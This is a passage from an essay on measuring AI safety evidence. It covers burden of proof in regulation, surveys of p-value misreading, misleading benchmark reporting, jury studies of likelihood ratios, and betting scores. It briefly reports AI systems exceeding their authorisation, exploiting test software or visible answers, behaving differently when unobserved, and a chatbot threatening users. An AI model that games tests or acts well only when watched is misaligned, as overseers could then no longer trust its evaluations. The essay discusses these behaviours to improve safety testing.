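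Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that regulators halt development if the justifications are inadequate. The developer would then bear the burden of proof for the argument as well as for the test. If they are right that some assumptions can't yet be justified, regulators would have to halt development of some systems now. One weakness of the proposal is that expert judgement has no known error rate. A report that gives "$56 against a 1% failure rate on proxy tasks" should not imply that the argument connecting those tasks to a catastrophe is as precise as that number.

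### The dispute over waiting for proof of harm

Politicians and researchers already argue about the burden of proof in AI policy, though not in the language of betting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who want strong evidence before governments act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several of the state's members of Congress opposed a safety bill, saying it addressed harms nobody had observed. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kinds of regulation until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more limited position in 2024, asking for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal".

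This side has a good case. Rules based on a guess can be useless or harmful, and they are often hard to repeal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate them. A warning that no test result could contradict is also useless for betting, as is the claim "our model is safe".

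Casper and colleagues answer that a high standard of evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies hold most of the relevant data and choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years calling for more research to delay regulation. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. A bet against the claim that at least one launch in ten fails would have turned $1 into only $2.58 after those nine launches.

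Casper and colleagues solve this by setting different standards for two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and they accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. They think a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because the rules produce evidence and burden developers comparatively little. They concede that the information might later lead to stricter rules, but they don't think a democracy should avoid collecting it for that reason.

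The two camps disagree less about process rules than their slogans suggest. Prominent supporters of evidence-based policy acknowledge the tobacco precedent, and they too want governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal threats. These measures would make cases in the table's "no test" row less common, whichever side carries the burden of proof.

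The harder disagreement is over rules that would block a release because of a catastrophe nobody can sample. Critics can't reach $20 against "safe" before the disaster happens, and the developer can't afford enough testing to reach $20 against "unsafe", so whichever side has to prove its case by testing alone will lose. Who should have to prove their case isn't a statistical question, because it depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. A regulator could reasonably make critics prove that a chatbot is rude while making its developer prove that it won't help build a weapon.

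## How are p-values and benchmark scores misread now?

Many people who read p-values in their work misinterpret them. Researchers have surveyed these mistakes since the 1980s. Almost all the respondents were academics, students or doctors, so the surveys don't measure how the public reads p-values, but there is little reason to expect the public to do better.

### What the experts get wrong

In 1986 Michael Oakes tested 70 British academic psychologists, all with at least two years of research experience. He described an invented experiment in which two groups differ and a significance test gives p = 0.01, then asked them to mark six statements about this result as true or false. All six are false, and the instructions warned that this was possible. Haller and Krauss, in *Misinterpretations of Significance* (2002), put the same question to psychology teachers and students at six German universities.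 Every student had passed a course that taught significance testing. Gigerenzer brings the results together in *Statistical Rituals* (2018). The table shows the percentage of each group that marked each statement as true.

| Statement (all false) | British psychologists (70) | German statistics teachers (30) | Other German psychology teachers (39) | German students (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim under test is certainly false | 1 | 10 | 15 | 34 |
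| You have found the probability that the claim is true | 36 | 17 | 26 | 32 |
| The experimental hypothesis is certainly true | 6 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| You can deduce the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 66 | 33 | 33 | 59 |
| If you reject the claim, you know the probability that you are wrong | 86 | 73 | 67 | 68 |
| 99% of repeat experiments would be significant | 60 | 37 | 49 | 41 |
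| At least one of the six | 97 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

Gigerenzer (2004) points out in *Mindless statistics* that all six errors make the p-value look more informative than it is.

Most people in every group, including the statistics teachers, wrongly believed the fifth statement, probably because it sounds like the false alarm rate. The statement is about the share of *rejections* that are mistakes, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of *true claims* that a test rejects. Suppose 1,000 developers each promise a failure rate of at most 1%. In fact, 900 of their models fail on exactly 1% of prompts and 100 fail on 3%. A tester runs 300 prompts on each model and rejects the promise if p is below 0.05, which takes at least 7 failures. She will reject about 29 of the true promises and about 80 of the false ones. Her false alarm rate is 3%, but 27% of her rejections are wrong.

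Later surveys found the same errors, but at different rates, perhaps because they asked the questions differently. Badenes-Ribera, Frias-Navarro and colleagues (2016), in *Misconceptions of the p-value among Chilean and Italian Academic Psychologists*, received answers from 134 Italians and 30 Chileans, only 7% of the people they contacted, about an article reporting p = 0.001. A third thought this result had shown the null hypothesis to be false, and 24% thought it had determined the null hypothesis's probability. In an earlier Spanish survey with the same statements, between 36% and 66% of each group of specialists thought the result had shown the null hypothesis to be false. But the Spaniards had to mark every statement true or false, while the Italians and Chileans ticked only the ones they thought true and could skip any they were unsure of. Badenes-Ribera and colleagues can't tell whether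 the format or the country made the difference.

People who work with statistics also often misread p-values. *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals* (Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel, 2022) reports on a 2016 survey of 75 Swedish doctoral students and 64 members of the country's societies for medical statistics and epidemiology. Nine in ten of the society members worked professionally with statistics. Respondents read that a test had given p = 0.024. They then chose whether this disproved the null hypothesis, made it improbable, or did neither, and whether it proved the researcher's own hypothesis, made it probable, or did neither. "Neither" was correct both times. Eight of the 64 society members and eight of the 75 students got both right.

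Those figures probably make the professionals look worse than they are. Somebody who picked "it shows that H₀ is improbable" may have meant only that the null hypothesis had become *less* probable, which is usually a fair conclusion from a low p-value. The questionnaire didn't offer that answer. It is harder to excuse the 24 people, six of them professionals, who said that the result proved the null hypothesis false.

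Half of the respondents had just read about a trial of a "new homeopathic treatment", and the other half had read the same text without the word "homeopathic". In the first group, 17% answered both questions correctly, compared with 6% in the second. That is 12 people against 4, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is plausible that people read statistics more carefully when they doubt the conclusion. If so, a regulator who trusts a developer might be the most likely to read too much into its p-value.

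The best sample comes from medicine. Gigerenzer cites a 2013 survey of American doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology. Of the 4,961 doctors, 4,713 took part, so the sample wasn't limited to those most interested in the subject. They had to say whether it was true or false that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is correct. Of those who took part, 46% said true, 42% correctly said false and the rest gave no answer. They would have done about as well by guessing, yet 71% rated their own statistical literacy as adequate or excellent.

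### Two errors that matter for safety tests

The sixth statement in the table treats 1 − p as the chance that a repeat of the experiment would succeed. Pooling the surveys, Gigerenzer finds this belief in 20% of psychologists who taught statistics or methodology, 39% of other academic psychologists and 66% of students. The student figure is a little less reliable, because 947 of the 991 students were asked about confidence intervals instead of p-values. Some students may have learned the belief from textbooks, one of which stated in 1975 that a result significant at the 0.05 level gives "odds of 95 out of 100" that the difference will hold up in future.

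In the test with 9 failures in 300 prompts, p was about 0.004, so a reader who makes this mistake would expect a second test to reject the developer's claim 99.6% of the time. If the model's true failure rate is 3%, a second run of 300 prompts has about an 80% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. If the developer's claim is true, the chance is about 3%. The actual chance depends on the true failure rate, which nobody knows and the test was meant to estimate. The mistake could do harm, because a regulator who thinks replication is nearly certain may see no reason to pay for a second test.

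Researchers make the opposite mistake with high p-values, taking a non-significant result to show that there is no effect. Gigerenzer reports that a review of sixty years of the *Journal of Applied Psychology* found this mistake in 38% of the articles. The surveys of individual psychologists provide little evidence about it, because nearly all of those surveys start from a significant result.

Suppose a tester runs only 100 prompts to check the promise that a model fails on at most 1% of prompts, and sees 2 failures. The p-value is 0.26, and a press release might say that an outside test "found no significant evidence" of a problem. But a model that fails on 3% of prompts would have 2 or fewer failures in 42% of such tests. Tests this weak are common in published science. In 3,801 articles on psychology and cognitive neuroscience from 2011 to 2014, the median chance of detecting an effect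 was 44% for medium-sized effects and 12% for small ones.

### What a bare percentage hides

Almost anyone can read "97% safe", so benchmark scores mislead mostly because of what developers leave out. The simplest omission is the number of cases. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

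Developers report uncertainty inconsistently, even within one release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives 95% intervals for one set of results, but the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives its main alignment result as two percentages without intervals. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

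How much this means depends on the number of cases. Suppose there were 25 for each model, so that the older one overstepped 12 times and the newer one never. If the two were equally prone to overstepping, all 12 incidents would fall to the older model only about once in 23,000 tests, so the improvement would be beyond serious doubt. The newer model's true rate would be much less certain, because a model that oversteps 11% of the time would still get through 25 cases without an incident about one time in 20. With 1,000 cases and no incidents, the corresponding rate would be 0.3%. The missing number of cases therefore matters much more for judging whether the new model is safe than for judging whether it is better than the old one.

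The announcement also states that the older model was running "without production safeguards" but doesn't repeat the phrase for the newer one. OpenAI presumably tested both in the same way, but the sentence doesn't make that clear.

### Same model, different setup

A benchmark's setup can change a score by far more than sampling error does. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that an AI system must work out without instructions. It measures ability, not safety, but its organisers have documented the effect of setup unusually well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under different setups.

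In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built to do this. ARC Prize thinks both scores are worth having because the standard setup compares all models on the same terms and the adapted one better reflects what customers would get. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* likewise contrasts ARC's deliberately generic setup with commercial developers' practice of tuning the surrounding software to each model.

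The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. The 62.7% comes from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from a lower one, which scored highest of the six that ARC Prize tried. At the maximum setting, the adapted score was 98.6%. The difference is small beside the 36-point gap between the setups, but taking the highest of six scores tends to overstate a model's ability a little. In the standard setup, the model even scored lower at the low setting (17.5%) than with no reasoning (35.2%).

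ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes. In its announcement, OpenAI gives only the 99.9% when it says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The distinction is easily lost in summaries. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists the newer GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 reached that score only with the special setup.

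A developer wants the setup that gets the best performance from its model when a test measures useful ability, but would look better with the worst setup when the test measures whether the model can help build a weapon. A reader who sees "the model completed 17.5% of the dangerous tasks" should therefore ask how many it would have completed with better software around it.

### A percentage of what?

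The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that gives models credit for admitting ignorance. *AA-Omniscience*, the 2025 paper introducing it, argues that benchmarks should measure whether a model knows when to abstain as well as how often it is right. One of the published figures is a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

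The formula doesn't include correct answers, so the rate is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong, though its name could easily lead people to quote it that way.

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate was much higher than the share of its responses that were wrong. At its highest setting, it answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. The hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions it didn't get right, or about 57%. A newspaper that reported "the model makes things up 57% of the time" would exaggerate almost fivefold, and the claim can't be true of a model that is right 79% of the time.

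Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Imagine a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it is more useful and no more misleading, but its rate rises to 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible rate. That may be why the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards. The rate is still useful for deciding whether to trust a model on questions it may not know the answer to, but it has to be read alongside the model's accuracy.

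### Which questions, and what they stand for

A score also depends on the test cases. When Artificial Analysis updated its test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Many benchmarks can barely separate the leading models. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high levels of this problem, called saturation. A one-point difference between two leading models on such a benchmark may reflect chance or the wording of the prompts.

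Models may also have seen published questions during training. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing scores on its public questions with scores on questions it keeps private. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average, which is good evidence that leaked questions aren't inflating scores on this benchmark. Developers of safety tests could use the same method.

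It is harder to check whether passing the test means what people take it to mean. Ulurmak and Kurban mention cases, described by the evaluation group METR, in which AI systems exploited the testing software or test answers they could see instead of doing the task. They also discuss experiments on whether models behave differently when it appears that nobody is watching. If a model behaves well only under observation, 10,000 test cases without a failure would give a very narrow interval for its failure rate, but that interval would be too low for unobserved use.

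### What a different measure could fix

Replacing the p-value with a betting score would prevent some of these mistakes. Readers couldn't subtract a score of $52 from 1 to get a supposed chance of replication, though they might still expect the next tester to make $52 too. The score also doesn't look like the probability that the developer is right, but readers could easily take it for odds of 52 to 1 that the developer is wrong. Experiments on odds and likelihood ratios are the way to find out how often they would. A bet doesn't stop readers from mistaking a weak result for proof of safety, since a developer can advertise a tester's losses as easily as a high p-value.

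The easiest way to fix a bare percentage is to report the counts, such as "9 failures in 300 prompts", and a confidence interval covers sampling error well enough for most purposes. Neither requires a bet. A bet does force someone to write down a precise claim first. A tester can't set odds on "the hallucination rate is below 10%" until she has decided what it is a percentage of, and which software and questions she will use to measure it. But she would have to decide the same things before calculating a p-value, so this benefit comes from testing a stated claim, however she reports the result.

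Betting can't correct the other faults, from the choice of questions to the setup, because they are in the test itself. The two ARC scores would become two very different sums of money, and readers would still need to know about the setups.

People may not want a new measure even where it would help. Gigerenzer describes how Geoffrey Loftus, who edited the journal *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, asked contributors to replace routine significance tests with graphs that had error bars. The share of articles relying on significance tests alone fell from 53% under his predecessor to 32% under Loftus, but was back at 55% by 2000. Many researchers insisted on their p-values, and so few knew how to calculate confidence intervals that Loftus estimated he had calculated about 100 for them himself. A regulator has more power than a journal editor, but even fewer people know how to calculate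 the measure it would be asking for.

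## Do people understand odds and bets better?

No published experiment seems to have tested how ordinary readers interpret betting scores. Chugg and colleagues nevertheless recommend the scores as "interpretable and intuitive" measures of evidence, and Shafer writes that their meaning is "aligned with our intuitions about likelihood ratios". Shafer's claim is easier to check, because since the 1990s researchers have been asking students, jurors and criminal-justice professionals how they interpret likelihood ratios.

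Most of these experiments concern criminal evidence. A participant reads that an expert has compared DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The expert says that the observations are 1,000 times more likely if the DNA came from the suspect than if it came from somebody else. The $52 from the invented safety test is the same kind of number as the 1,000.

The comparison with forensic testimony is limited. A forensic expert states a ratio and never mentions a stake, a win or a running total. The expert usually makes both hypotheses clear, while a reader told that "$1 became $52" has to guess what the tester bet on. Jurors also have reasons for caution that readers of a safety report don't, because their verdict may send someone to prison.

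Stating a ratio as money won on a bet could matter a good deal to how well readers understand it. Xiao-Li Meng of Harvard, commenting on Shafer's paper, recalled his own earlier complaint that units of likelihood have no real-life meaning. He thought the betting score gives them one, at least for data such as counts. If he is right, readers may understand bets better than bare ratios, so poor results for ratios wouldn't settle whether bets help. Bets would still have to give readers an understanding that the ratio alone does not.

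### How to tell whether a juror understood

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers published between 1996 and 2025 and concluded that this research does not answer the question in the title. The experts in these papers mostly gave the ratio itself, the probability of a coincidental match ("1 in 1,000"), or a phrase such as "strong support".

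To find out how much weight people gave the evidence, researchers ask for their odds before and after they hear it and calculate

effective likelihood ratio = odds afterwards ÷ odds beforehand.

Suppose a regulator thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that a model fails on 3% of prompts instead of the promised 1%. She reads that the test results are 52 times as probable at 3% as at 1%, and raises her odds to 2 to 1. She has multiplied her odds by 8, so her effective likelihood ratio is 8. By Bayes' theorem, she should have multiplied them by 52, which gives 13 to 1.

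Morrison and colleagues sort most of the results under three kinds of understanding:

- *Sensitivity* means giving more weight to stronger evidence.
- *Orthodoxy* means changing one's odds by the amount that Bayes' theorem requires, so that the effective ratio equals the stated one.
- *Coherence* means avoiding logical errors, such as mistaking the likelihood ratio for the odds of guilt.

The regulator in the example might be sensitive, but she isn't orthodox. Whether she is coherent depends on how she reached her answer.

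### Perhaps only two sizes of number

Eleven of the 17 papers tested sensitivity to the size of the ratio, and with a few exceptions people gave more weight to the larger ratio, whatever the format. This is encouraging, but the tests were easy, since most experiments compared only two values, often as far apart as 100 and 1 million.

Experiments that tested more values are less reassuring. In 2013, Kristy Martire and colleagues found that a ratio of 450 changed the typical participant's opinion more than 4.5 did, but 495,000 changed it no more than 450. Ribeiro and colleagues tried five ratios in 2023. Readers reacted about equally to 5 and 55. They reacted more strongly to 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about equally to those three. In a 2020 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues had found no difference between 5,500 and 5.5 million.

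Morrison and colleagues suspect that people have roughly two reactions to a likelihood ratio, one for small numbers and one for large, with the switch somewhere between 100 and 450. They formed this idea after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it directly. People may also do better when they can compare two statements side by side. In one study, most participants could tell which of two very large ratios was stronger evidence. But 18% of those who compared probabilities of a coincidental match thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million.

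If betting scores work the same way, a newspaper reader would react similarly to $5 and $52, and would not distinguish $500 from $500,000. Most of Shafer's suggested scale, on which 5 merits attention and 100 might be conclusive, would fall on one side of the point where the reader's reaction switches. The switch would also exaggerate the effect of chance. Two runs on the same model could easily earn $1.81 and $1,490, and the reader would dismiss the first report and take the second as damning.

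### Readers move less than the numbers say they should

Nine papers tested orthodoxy, and participants generally failed. With one possible exception, the average effective ratio was always weaker than the stated one, usually by a lot. When the stated ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. In a 2021 study by Agnes Bali and colleagues, the stated ratio was 100 and the median effective ratio was below 10 in all three formats.

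Help with the arithmetic made little difference. In 2002 Nance and Morris told people eligible to serve on juries that a match was 25 times more likely if the suspect was the source. The median effective ratio, the one implied by how much people changed their estimates, was between 4.5 and 9. Among participants who also received a chart that converted any starting probability into the correct final one, the median was between 4.1 and 5.4.

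The possible exception is a 2016 study by Bayer and colleagues, in which the typical participant updated by about the right power of ten after seeing the ratio with a full scale of verbal labels. But the answer options were inconsistent, and Morrison and colleagues could not understand how the effective ratios were calculated from them.

These results are weaker evidence than they might seem that readers would understate a betting score (the safer mistake for a developer's reputation), because some of the shortfall comes from how the experiments asked their questions. Many asked for a probability in whole percentages, so even somebody who moved from 1% to 99% would have an effective ratio of only 9,801. Several asked about guilt when the expert had spoken only about where the DNA came from, and an innocent person can leave DNA at a crime scene.

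Jurors also have good reason to consider laboratory errors. A juror who believes that laboratories wrongly report a match 1 time in 100 should treat a stated ratio of 1 million as about 100, because an error is far more likely than a coincidental match. But to justify an effective ratio below 10, she would have to expect such errors more than 1 time in 10. Distrust of laboratories is therefore a reasonable explanation for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

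The effect of distrust shows most clearly in a 2015 experiment by William Thompson and Eryn Newman. They gave 541 people a case in which an expert had matched either DNA or a shoeprint, with a likelihood ratio of 100 or 1 million. Participants gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA. When the evidence was a shoeprint and the expert stated the ratio or put it into words, participants who answered in odds reacted no more strongly to 1 million than to 100. They did react more strongly to 1 million when the expert gave the probability of a coincidental match, and it isn't clear why.

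People seem to judge such a number partly by what they think the method can show. A reader who doubts that 300 prompts can reveal much about an AI system would probably discount the $52 too, though perhaps less if a tester she trusts had reported it. That would be sensible, but it makes understanding hard to measure. In a 2025 experiment, Bali and Martire varied the format, put weaknesses into some of the expert reports, and asked participants how much weight, from 0 to 100, they would give the whole report in deciding guilt. Someone who answers 40 may have misunderstood the ratio, or may have understood it and noticed the weaknesses.

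### When weak support backfires

In the 2013 experiments by Martire and colleagues, some participants heard that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt. The phrase stood for a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which should have made them slightly more suspicious, but the typical participant became less inclined to believe the suspect guilty. Researchers call this the **weak-evidence effect**. Perhaps people assume that a prosecution expert who had stronger evidence would have presented it. Weak support for innocence, however, didn't make participants think the suspect guilty.

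The effect depends heavily on the format. In a second study, from 2014, Martire and colleagues found it in 64% of participants who received only the verbal phrase, 32% of those who also saw the whole verbal scale with its numerical ranges, 38% of those who saw a mark on an unnumbered line, and 13% of those who received a plain number.

A betting report would regularly contain weak evidence of this kind. The tester who bet on a 2% failure rate and saw 5 failures in 300 prompts finished with $1.60, which counts slightly against the developer. A reader who expects bets to pay off in tens or hundreds of dollars might take such a small win as good news for the developer. Going by the 2014 study, fewer people would misread the number than would misread a press release that called the result "weak evidence against the claim".

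Experts also disagree about what verbal labels should mean. On a scale based on European forensic guidelines, a ratio of 20 is "moderate" support, and "extremely strong" is reserved for a million or more. Shafer reports that the statistician Harold Jeffreys considered about 10 to 32 "strong" and 100 decisive. A developer and its critics could therefore describe the same score differently, and each could cite a respectable scale. Morrison and colleagues regard the correspondence between words and numbers as arbitrary and advise against presenting the words alone.

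### "It's 52 to 1 that the system is unsafe"

The best-known error in this field is the **prosecutor's fallacy**, in which someone treats a likelihood ratio as if it were the odds of the hypothesis. For example, an expert says a match is 1,000 times more likely if the suspect left the DNA than if someone else did. A juror concludes that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect left it, and so ignores everything else known about the case.

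The corresponding mistake with a betting score is to read "$1 became $52" as "the odds are 52 to 1 that the system is unsafe". Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 models whose developers all promise a failure rate of at most 1%. Of these, 950 fail on exactly 1% of prompts and 50 fail on 3%. If a tester runs 300 prompts on each model, about 7 of the 50 bad models and 2 or 3 of the 950 good ones will have exactly 9 failures. A model with that result therefore has about a 73% chance of being bad, whereas reading the score as odds would give 98%.

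Someone who misreads the result this way also takes "fails on 3% of prompts instead of 1%" to mean "unsafe", although whether 3% is unsafe depends on what counts as a failure.

How common the fallacy seems depends heavily on how researchers test for it. They can ask people whether a false interpretation is correct, or ask people for their own odds and check whether these fit the fallacy. The table gives the percentage of participants who seemed to commit it.

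| Study | What participants did | Given a likelihood ratio | Given a match probability | Given words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Newman (2015) | Accepted at least one of two false interpretations | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Bali and colleagues (2021) | Failed to recognise a false interpretation | 93% | 74% | 84% |
| Nance and Morris (2002) | Gave a probability that fits the fallacy | 8% | 2% | not tested |

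Morrison and colleagues think the high figures may come from careless reading. One of Thompson and Newman's false interpretations was that the defendant was 100 times more likely than a random person to have left the DNA. This is worded so much like the expert's actual statement that a hurried participant could approve it without believing it. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the fallacy may be less common than many people fear.

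For safety reports, though, careless reading is a large part of the problem. Journalists will paraphrase the score, and the public will read the paraphrase once. Readers who accept a false sentence because it resembles the true one are making the same mistake as Thompson and Newman's participants. The high error rates may therefore be a better guide to how the public will understand a published report, and the low rates to how someone will understand it when using it to make a decision.

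Professional experience helps but doesn't remove the error. Taroni and Aitken (1998) showed people excerpts from real cases, three of which contained the fallacy. Students of forensic medicine accepted those three as correct 69% of the time, students of forensic science 32% and criminal-justice professionals 15%.

*Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested an explanation using video testimony about a voice recording. The expert gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000, and for some participants also explained what such a ratio means and how to apply it. Of the 232 people who heard the explanation, 7 changed their odds by exactly the right amount, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't hear it. The prosecutor's fallacy appeared in 13% of those who heard the explanation and 17% of the others, a difference that could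 easily be due to chance. These figures leave out answers from people who started at even odds, because for them the fallacy gives the correct result.

That is one study, and its explanation was flawed. The expert's worked example used a ratio of 4 instead of the one in the case, and it started from even odds, so it may have accidentally taught the fallacy. A better explanation might work, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a paragraph on how to read the score will prevent the misreading.

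It is hard to guess whether stating the result in money would make the fallacy more or less common. A racegoer knows that if a horse returns $52 for $1, the bookmaker thought it very unlikely to win. The same reasoning suggests that the safety test result was unlikely if the developer's claim is true. That is correct, because a true claim produces a score of 52 or more in at most 1 test in 52. But a racegoer could easily go on to conclude that the developer has a 1 in 52 chance of being right, which is the same mistake many researchers make with p-values. Someone who has never been to a racetrack might conclude this without first thinking about how unlikely the result was.

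### One result or several

Medical researchers have compared odds with *natural frequencies*, which may be the strongest alternative. Natural frequencies are counts of people or cases in an imagined group, such as the 1,000 models above. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 medical and psychology students a problem about an unnamed virus. Each student used both formats, in random order.

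With natural frequencies, the students read that 10 of 1,000 people are infected, and that 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 uninfected people test positive, so 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected. With odds, they read that the odds of infection are 10 to 990 and that a positive test multiplies them by 8, which gives 80 to 990. Both come to about an 8% chance of infection. The students then had to work out the chance of infection after a second positive test. With odds, they only had to multiply by 8 again to get 640 to 990. With natural frequencies, they had to convert the counts into rates and apply these to the 8 and the 95 to get about 6 out of 15.

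| | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Correct after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| How easy the information seemed (median, −50 to 50) | 19 | −15 |
| How accurate the test seemed (median, higher is better) | −12 | 8 |

Students did better with natural frequencies when the problem involved one test result, and better with odds when it involved two. Among the psychology students, the advantage of natural frequencies was less clear and could have been chance. The advantage of odds was clearer among students who had answered the first question correctly. Of these, 29 of 71 also solved the second question with odds, compared with 12 of 119 with natural frequencies. But even with odds, nearly nine in ten of all the students got the two-test problem wrong.

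Students also made different mistakes with each format. With one test and natural frequencies, the most common mistake was to answer "8 out of 10", which is the share of infected people who test positive. This resembles the prosecutor's fallacy, since it confuses the chance of a positive test given infection with the chance of infection given a positive test. With odds, students who made a mistake most often multiplied the first number correctly but also changed the second, writing 80 to 920, for example, perhaps to keep the total at 1,000. That mistake hardly changes the answer, so counting only correct answers makes the odds format look a little worse than it is.

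A bettor's running total grows by multiplication, as the odds do in the second task. The tester has already done the multiplication, so the reader of a series of safety tests can look at the latest total instead of combining several p-values or percentages in her head. Schulz and colleagues did not test this advantage. The reader still has to combine the total with her own starting odds, the kind of step that only 21.6% of the students managed.

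For a single test, natural frequencies may be the easiest format to understand, and they work for p-values too. In the discussion of Shafer's paper, Paul Vos of East Carolina University argued that a p-value is not too complicated if it is described simply as a proportion. "If the developer's claim were true, 4 in every 1,000 tests like this would go at least this badly" is much easier to follow than "p is about 0.004". Shafer's comparison of two reports for teenagers would be fairer if it worded the p-value this way.

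### Do readers remember that long shots win?

Shafer's other psychological claim is that readers of a betting score "will not forget that a long shot can succeed by sheer luck".

People in the forensic experiments held back from large ratios, probably because they doubted the method or the expert. They discounted the shoeprint evidence more than the DNA evidence, although a one-in-a-million coincidence is equally unlikely for both. One could argue that the experiments support him, since people may have held back because they remembered that coincidences happen. But if they had been allowing only for luck, they should have discounted both equally.

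The virus study gives a more direct reason for concern. The students rated the accuracy of the same test in both formats. They found odds harder to understand, but they rated the test as more accurate when they read that a positive result raises the odds eightfold. The test isn't especially good, since 95 of the 103 people who test positive the first time are uninfected. The phrase "multiplied her money by 52" might well have the same effect on readers, which would work against the caution that Shafer expects.

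Christian Hennig, another of the discussants, cited psychological research suggesting that people often bet irrationally. He also noted that men and women differ in how they bet and in their attitudes to betting, so the same report might work differently for different readers. Shafer's reply also gives some reason for doubt. He writes that financiers in the 20th and 21st centuries have reproduced old betting systems because people forgot what the 19th century had learned about them. People who trust a system because it has been winning are overlooking the possibility that it was lucky.

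Shafer may still be right about a single, isolated bet. Most people who hear that a stranger won at 50 to 1 on a horse will think the stranger was lucky. But a safety tester is an expert who bet for a reason, and her report presents the win as a finding. Readers could easily credit the win to skill, as they would a successful investor's gains. No evidence described here shows whether they would compare her to the stranger or the investor.

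### What an experiment would have to do

In their forensic research, Morrison and colleagues list mistakes that the missing experiment should avoid. Researchers could show different groups the same safety test result as a bet, a likelihood ratio or a p-value in natural frequencies. They should ask each person to state odds in their own numbers before and after seeing the result. The background story should lead people to start well away from even odds, because otherwise a correct answer would look the same as the prosecutor's fallacy. Researchers could also use scores of $5, $52, $500 and $5,000 to see whether readers really have only two reactions.

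Morrison and colleagues also recommend asking people two separate questions: what they now believe, and what they would believe if they took the stated number at face value. Comparing the answers would help distinguish distrust of the number from misunderstanding of it. A study could also test Shafer's claims by asking participants how likely it is that the tester was merely lucky and, a week later, having them try to explain the result to a friend.

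Shafer thinks the crucial choice may be whom to recruit, and suggests statisticians, poker players, scientists, students or teenagers. In a related study, *Comparing researchers' degree of dichotomous thinking*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues examined how social and behavioural scientists' confidence in an effect depends on p-values and on Bayes factors. Bayes factors are essentially the same as betting scores when the claim under test specifies a single distribution. For AI safety, the most useful participants would be the officials who have to act on such reports and the journalists who have to paraphrase them.

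## Is a betting score harder to manipulate or misstate?

A reader can understand a betting score and still be fooled by the person who produced it. Betting rules out some of the many ways testers can make evidence look stronger than it is. It exposes others only if someone other than the tester keeps a record of the bets, and it does nothing about faults in the test itself.

### Stopping at a good moment

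The best-documented trick is to check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good. A tester might calculate a p-value after every batch of data and announce a finding as soon as it drops below 0.05. Each check adds another chance of a false finding. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the chance that such a tester will report a difference between two equally good treatments. The bottom row shows the upper limit on that chance for a tester who bets instead, and announces a finding when her $1 becomes $20.

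| Number of checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, stopping at p < 0.05 | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 37% | 53% | 100% |
| False alarms, stopping at $20 | ≤ 5% | ≤ 5% | ≤ 5% | ≤ 5% | ≤ 5% | ≤ 5% | ≤ 5% |

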